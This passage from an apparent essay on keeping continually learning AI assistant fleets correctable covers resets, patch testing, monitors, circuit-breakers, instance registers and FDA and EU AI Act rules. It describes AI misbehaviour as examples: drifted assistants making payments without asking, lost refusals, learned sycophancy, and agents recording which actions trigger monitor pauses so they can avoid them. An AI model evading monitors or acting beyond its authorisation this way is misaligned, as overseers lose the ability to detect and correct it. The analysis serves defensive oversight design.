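(L and λ had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Losing L once every T days costs L/T per day. The chance that an instance drifts between two resets is about λT, provided that this is small. Drift begins halfway through the interval on average and then does harm for T/2 days. The expected harm is therefore λT × H × T/2 per interval, or λHT/2 per day. The total cost per day is

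L/T + λHT/2

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −L/T² + λH/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2L/(λH))

At this interval, lost learning and drift do equal harm per day. Because of the square root, drift that does four times as much harm only halves the interval.

Suppose each reset costs the user $50 of time. If 100 assistants in a million drift over 100 days, λ is one in a million per day. An unauthorised payment of $10,000 every 1,000 days does an average of $10 of harm a day.

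| Situation | L | λ | H | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare drift, $10,000 payments | $50 | 0.000001 | $10 | 3,162 days |
| Rare drift, $1 million payments | $50 | 0.000001 | $1,000 | 316 days |
| More common drift, $10,000 payments | $50 | 0.001 | $10 | 100 days |

In the first case, regular resets are hardly worth doing. In the third case, resetting every 100 days costs a total of about $1 per assistant per day, while resetting every week would cost about $7, nearly all of it from lost learning.

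The formula assumes that nobody notices the drift before the next reset, and that every reset loses the same amount of usefulness. The second assumption is reasonable if an assistant learns most of what it needs in its first few weeks. If it instead became more useful by the same amount every day for years, the benefit and the harm of waiting would both grow in proportion to T, and no interval would balance them. The developer should then never reset the assistant if its daily gain in usefulness exceeds λH, and otherwise should not let it learn at all.

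Frequent resets could also stop drift from spreading. Suppose each drifted assistant converts one other per week, and the developer spreads the fleet's resets evenly over time. A newly drifted assistant then has, on average, half the reset interval left before it is reset. If the interval is shorter than two weeks, each drifted assistant converts fewer than one other on average, and the number of drifted assistants tends to fall. This works only if the drift doesn't survive in a file that the reset assistants read.

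### Shulman's saved minds

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed regular resets for software emulations of individual human brains, which people could copy in huge numbers. Testers would examine one saved emulation exhaustively, with psychological tests and staged situations. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, so its values would have little time to diverge. If a job needed special knowledge, one emulation would learn it, and its operators would save a new snapshot to copy from.

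This would restore most of the advantages of having a single version, because tests of one saved state would apply to every new copy. But the emulations would have to accept being deleted. Shulman thinks some would, because they saw a copy's survival as their own or cared more about a shared goal. Human-like minds may object to deletion in ways that today's assistants do not, so this obstacle may not apply to a fleet of assistants.

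In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the method would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may learn things that are hard to merge into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson expected the workers in each range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation.

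A developer of assistants could similarly keep 1,000 tested templates, one per occupation, and reset each assistant to the template for its user's work. Testing each template with 3,000 queries would take 3 million queries in total, compared with 3 billion to test the whole fleet. A reset would then erase only what the assistant had learned about its own user.

The political risks are more serious. Shulman himself warns that an ideologically uniform army and police force, made of copies that never drift, could sustain a permanent totalitarian state. Cold Takes describes a similar danger, that whoever runs a community of digital people could program it to return to an earlier state if its rulers or dominant religion change. Resets preserve the values of whoever chose the saved state, including values that later experience would have corrected.

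Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests preserving minds so that people can ask them about future choices. A developer could similarly keep the tested version of an assistant unchanged and consult it about proposed corrections while the working instances keep learning.

### Users who want the old system back

Users may oppose a correction even if it works. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika removed erotic role play for users worldwide. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, report that users mourned and their mental health worsened, as happens when people lose a partner. The share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough*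 (2026).

On 24 March, Replika's owner let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues propose that users felt a break in their companion's identity, as if the original were gone. In their survey, active users said they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The 101 participants came from Replika forums, so they were probably more attached than most users.

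OpenAI met similar resistance when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. It restored the old model after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The posts concerned emotional attachment, established ways of working, and whether the newer models were adequate replacements. Wu concludes that users don't necessarily see a technical successor as a replacement. Because every post carried the campaign's hashtag, the study can't show how common these concerns were among all users.

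In both cases, all users lost the same system, whereas a reset would take away something only one user had. The users who objected most might be those whose assistants most needed correction. The A/B tests suggested that people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. If a developer corrected instances only with their users' consent, it might correct the most flattering ones last.

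Users can also undo a correction by pasting a description of the old character into a reset assistant, much as the makers of "spores" do with spiral personas. A developer who wants users to cooperate has a reason to prefer the narrowest remedy that works, because deleting one false note takes less from the user than a full reset. The formula for the reset interval can include the user's attachment as part of L. If losing a familiar assistant costs its user $5,000 instead of $50, the best interval becomes ten times as long.

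### Testing the corrected instances

When all instances share a version, a developer can test a repair once for all of them. When instances differ, a patch that works on one may fail on another, as the three Llama variants that got worse show. For high-stakes uses, Han and Takahashi recommend testing each model with and without the patch before release. They consider an untested patch acceptable only for lower-stakes uses or as a temporary measure.

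The developer has to check that the fault is gone and that useful learning has survived. An unchanged average score doesn't show that the learning survived, because an instance may gain some right answers while losing others. Chen and colleagues therefore also count "negative flips", the previously right answers that become wrong after an upgrade.

Showing that a rare fault is gone takes many queries. Before the correction, the assistants paid without asking only once in 1,000 payment queries. If a corrected assistant makes no mistakes in 3,000 such queries, the developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is now below once in 1,000. To show a tenfold improvement, it would have to pass about 30,000 queries without a mistake. At a tenth of a cent per query, testing each of 100 corrected assistants this way costs $3,000. Patching the shared model would change all million assistants, and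 testing them all would cost $30 million.

A gradual release would reduce the harm from a bad patch. If a patch harms 1% of instances, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The developer could patch and test those 300 first, record which version each instance had, and continue only if the results were good. But if the patch harms one instance in 10,000, the developer would need a sample of 30,000 for the same chance.

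Even a successful test doesn't stay valid for long, because a corrected assistant goes back to the same user and keeps learning.

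## Limits on learning that keep a fleet correctable

A developer can delete a false note only if the instances store what they learn as notes, and can patch only the instances it can still reach. Both depend on choices the developer makes before release about how the instances will learn and where they will run.

### Bounded and readable updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 LessWrong sequence, classifies an instance's updates by whether they are bounded and whether they are legible. Updates are bounded if they can move the instance only so far from the version that testers examined before release. They are legible if people can see what the instance has learned, usually because it stores this as text. Both properties come in degrees. For example, researchers can interpret some weight changes, and a text may be too long for anyone to have time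 to read.

According to the essay, all the risks it discusses are "much more severe" when updates are unbounded and unreadable. When updates are bounded and readable, a developer can look for a changed goal in a text file, notice when a note has spread between instances, and remove the memories of an instance that has drifted too far. With an adapter, the developer can do only the last of these, because they can switch it off but can't read it.

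Readable memory also helps guard against lessons that build up over many harmless-looking messages. A filter that checked pupils' messages to the tutor's assistant one at a time might flag none of them. But if the assistant then wrote in its memory that its user is a security professional, the filter could check that one sentence.

Limits on learning matter because an instance's job can reward bad habits. The essay treats deployment as a further phase of training in which the aim is to do the assigned job well, and notes that people paid by the hour can become less honest about their time. Similarly, an assistant whose user praises fast payment might learn to stop asking before it pays. How far this habit develops depends on the limits set on its learning.

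Most of today's fleets have a frozen base model and separate notes, so their learning is readable. The only bound on that learning is that the developer can remove the notes. While the notes are in place, they can change behaviour a great deal, as they did for the coding agent that lost nearly half its refusals.

### Pressure towards unbounded learning

The essay rates it "somewhat unlikely" that AI companies will offer the public agents with unbounded, unreadable learning, especially if readable learning is good enough to automate most office jobs. It also predicts that open-source developers will release such agents once continual learning is widespread. If those agents turn out to be much more capable, companies may offer them too.

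Some work may also be too hard for agents that learn only through text. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing whole new fields would require changes to the weights, because no context window could substitute for centuries of new, interrelated knowledge. He also doubts that language models can invent such fields at all. This limit matters for agents that do mathematics or cancer research, but not for an assistant that settles invoices. The essay suggests that companies might keep unbounded agents in-house or share them with trusted partners, and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. Customers would then all run the same version again, apart from their own notes.

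One drawback of readable memory is that it is easy to copy. If files contain everything an agent has learned, the agent or a person can start a second agent from the same files without stealing any weights. The copy inherits the drift, and deleting the false note from the original does not remove it from the copy. The essay still treats unreadable shared memory as the greater concern. For correction this seems right, because a developer can at least search for copied text in any instance it has access to.

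### Stable update rules

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend that developers choose ways of learning that keep a system predictable. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together whenever both receive the same input. If each step multiplies the gap between them by at most k, and k is less than 1, then

gap(n) ≤ kⁿ × gap(0)

This is the opposite of sensitive dependence, in which small gaps grow. It also means two instances with the same steady input can't settle into different habits.

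For example, let x again stand for how readily an assistant acts without asking, and let e be how strongly the week's experience favours doing so, both from 0 to 1. Suppose that

new x = 0.8x + 0.2e

If two assistants start at 0.300 and 0.301 and have the same experiences, the gap between them shrinks to less than 0.0002 after eight weeks. Under the earlier textbook formula, it grew to 0.27. Mistaken lessons also fade. One misleading week, with e at 1 instead of 0, raises x by 0.2, but ten weeks later only about 0.02 of that is left, even if nobody finds the fault.

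Useful lessons fade just as fast, so a user who explained a rule once would have to explain it again. The tutor's assistant would also still drift under steady pressure, though more predictably. If e stays at 1 because pupils push back every week, an assistant that starts at 0 reaches 0.89 after ten weeks. In a fleet that learns through notes, a language model usually writes the updates, so the developer would have to measure k rather than set it.

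What a system seeks out also affects how stable it is. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect a curious system to be more sensitive to small differences, but also to visit states that tests might otherwise miss. One that avoids surprises would be steadier but could get stuck in a bad habit.

### Gates and circuit-breakers

Gated learning stops an instance from accumulating more experience than forecasts can reliably cover. If forecasts of an assistant's behaviour are reliable for 30 days, the assistant would learn for 30 days, then keep working with its memory fixed until it passed a test. No assistant would learn for more than a month without a check. If one assistant in the fleet drifts each day, no more than about 30 will have drifted since their last test. Even with the gate, testing the whole fleet would still cost $3 million each month.

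The essay describes a finer gate, which holds back each update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on. If an assistant paid without asking and the monitor objected, the assistant would learn nothing from the episode. A monitor that knew the refund policy could have stopped the customer-service agent from learning to hand out refunds. However, this gate stops only faults the monitor recognises at the time.

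A circuit-breaker pauses or rolls back learning when a predictive monitor detects that an instance is becoming hard to predict or heading towards untested behaviour. False alarms do less damage here than in most checks. If the monitor wrongly paused 1% of sound assistants each month, 10,000 would stop learning for a while, but they would keep working and keep what they had already learned.

A pause also leaves existing drift in place, so an assistant that has stored a false note about payments will keep acting on it. Slow drift may never trigger the breaker. The tutor's assistant changes slowly and predictably, so the developer would need a second trigger based on forecasts of bad behaviour.

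The developer must also prevent instances from learning about the alarms. According to the essay, an agent that learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past the monitor. An assistant might do this by writing a single note of which actions led to a pause, and other assistants could read the note in a shared file.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report no tests of stable rules, gates or circuit-breakers. The closest tested method is the live defence by Pan and colleagues, which rewrote suspicious notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that adoption is voluntary, and that market pressure and concern for reputation will persuade only some developers to use these designs.

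### Drift bounds, logs and fixed components

Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post, which proposes measures that regulators could require. He says none of them is fully developed.

A drift bound would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its tested state, and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. A lot depends on how the developer measures distance:

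- **Distance in weights** can be misleading, because safety may collapse suddenly at a threshold, as Wang and colleagues found.
- **Distance in text** is worse, because "My user approves all payments in advance" is only seven words long.
- **Distance in behaviour** is closer to what matters, but a limit of 10 points on exploit requests would flag the security firm's assistant as well as the tutor's. An assistant that pays without asking on one query in a thousand has moved by only 0.1 points, which is too little for any practical limit to detect.

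A drift bound is therefore most useful for large shifts in behaviour that no user should want to change, and it would not find the 100 drifted assistants.

Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns from deployment. When an assistant made its first unauthorised payment, the developer could look up when it stored the note that led to it and which message prompted that note, instead of searching through old snapshots. The developer could then search a million logs for similar entries. This would find other assistants with similar notes, but miss any that had developed the same habit in another way.

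Logs would also help determine whether a harm came from the original training, from later learning, or from both together, a problem Barez raises. But a log may preserve private details that a user has asked the assistant to forget. Logs of weight changes would be much harder to interpret than logs of notes.

Barez's third proposal is to separate the stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from the components that learn. In an ordinary network, the same weights hold the safety behaviour and change during learning, so learning can overwrite safety training. A fleet with a frozen base model already has this separation, but the coding agent's refusals show that notes can change what a model does even when its safety training is intact.

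A stricter separation would take some decisions away from the assistant. If the payment service itself asked the user to confirm every payment, none of the 100 drifted assistants could make a payment without the user's confirmation, and the developer would not have to find them. This works only for actions that pass through a service the developer or customer controls, so it doesn't help with flattery or advice on writing exploits.

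Barez hopes that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will eventually reduce the work of checking. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those 50 after every update and might see damage before behaviour changed. He acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. Such tools would suit adapters better than notes, because notes leave the weights unchanged and a tool would have to test whether the features still became active with the notes in the context window.

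He would also replace one-off approval with continuous certification, in which regulators watch a model's behaviour in real time. With a million instances, regulators would probably watch totals and averages, which hide rare outliers.

### Character training during deployment

Developers use character training to give a model stable values and personality. The essay suggests that they might have to continue this training for systems whose weights change during use. As a possible example, it cites Jackson and colleagues (2026), who describe giving a model a small amount of character training each day before redeploying it.

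In a fleet of adapters, nobody would need to know which instances have drifted, because daily training would pull all of them back towards the same values. If each session took one minute on one GPU, a million adapters would need about 17,000 GPU-hours a day. The training could have side effects that differ between instances, as the safety patch by Han and Takahashi did. The training would also be unlikely to restore each customer's own rules, such as spending limits, unless it included them.

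The essay is cautiously optimistic that better character training will become hard to override, but it presents no results for instances that learn separately. It also leaves open whether methods that let a system keep learning skills will work as well for values. Most of today's fleets could not use this remedy, because their instances share one frozen base model and training it changes all of them at once.

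### A register of instances

To correct an instance, a developer has to know that it exists and how to reach it. Barez notes that a name such as "GPT-4-0613" currently identifies a specific model, but a continuously learning model has no natural point where it becomes a new version. In a fleet, a useful label would have to identify both the instance and the date.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving identifiers to individual instances and making information about each instance available to those who deal with it. They compare these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about others of the same type. After an incident, an investigator could find out who is responsible for the system, and anyone affected would know whom to ask to shut it down. They count a single chat session as an instance, whereas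 a fleet's register would have to track each assistant across sessions.

To help the developer correct drift, the register should list each assistant's base model, its latest test and patch, and what it has permission to do. Permissions would help the developer decide which assistants to test first. If only 5% of the million assistants could make payments, testing those 50,000 would take 150 million queries, compared with 3 billion for all of them. The register would also need a new entry whenever someone copied an assistant, since the copy would then learn separately.

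Assistants on customers' own machines are harder to correct. A customer may refuse an update or keep the machine offline, and the developer may have no right to read the notes. If a patch missed 2% of the fleet, 20,000 assistants would remain unpatched, including about two of the 100 drifted ones. With a register, the developer could at least tell those customers about the fault.

If the base model's weights are public, anyone can start unregistered instances. Other services could still limit what these instances do. A bank, for example, could refuse payment requests from any assistant without a current identifier. This would not stop an unregistered assistant from writing exploits on its owner's computer.

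### Medical devices that adapt to one site

Regulators already have rules for AI products that change after release, including products that change differently in different places. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

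FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan should describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them. FDA reissued this nonbinding guidance in August 2025.

The plan should state whether each change is global (the same for all devices) or local (different between clinical sites or patients). The manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify any local changes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the August version keeps this distinction and the one between automatic and manual changes. The FDA suggests setting limits on how far automatic changes can go, which amounts to bounded learning.

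One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, for whom data had been scarce, and tests it as planned. It then installs the new version only at the sites where it applies, with no new submission. In a variant, the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so the change needs a new submission even though it was planned.

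Improvements can fall outside a plan too. In another example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can market the device for prediction.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original would catch slow drift like that of the tutor's assistant. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

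Other provisions resemble a register. Labelling should describe site-specific changes, and a new version of a device that carries a unique identifier needs a new identifier. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will track adverse events for different updates, and whether it has a plan for rolling updates back. The first principle in the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, is that plans should be "focused and bounded", with ways to detect a failing change and to revert or stop it.

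This approach works best when a manufacturer can list the changes in advance. The FDA wants a limited number of specific, verifiable changes that stay within the device's intended use. Ventilator software has few settings, but a general assistant learns procedures and preferences that nobody could list beforehand. The guidance also leaves test design and pass criteria to each plan. A manufacturer with 20 hospital sites could test every local version. A million assistants that change daily would produce up to 365 million versions a year, so the manufacturer could realistically test only the learning method and a sample of its results.

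### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception for planned changes. A provider must put a high-risk AI system through a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 requires such systems to minimize the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

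Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release, in proportion to the risk. If the provider finds that the system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. This is hard to do without knowing where the system's copies are.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An assistant that only settles invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

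The Act does not specify how many instances a provider must test, and it has no separate category for copies that learn on their own. A provider might therefore try to meet the monitoring duty with fleet averages, which would miss 100 drifted assistants in a million. The scope of the exception for predetermined changes also depends on how specific those changes have to be. If "the assistant adapts to its user's preferences" is specific enough, the exception could cover a lot of drift as well as useful learning. But if providers have to describe each change as precisely as the FDA expects, few general-purpose assistants that learn separately could qualify.
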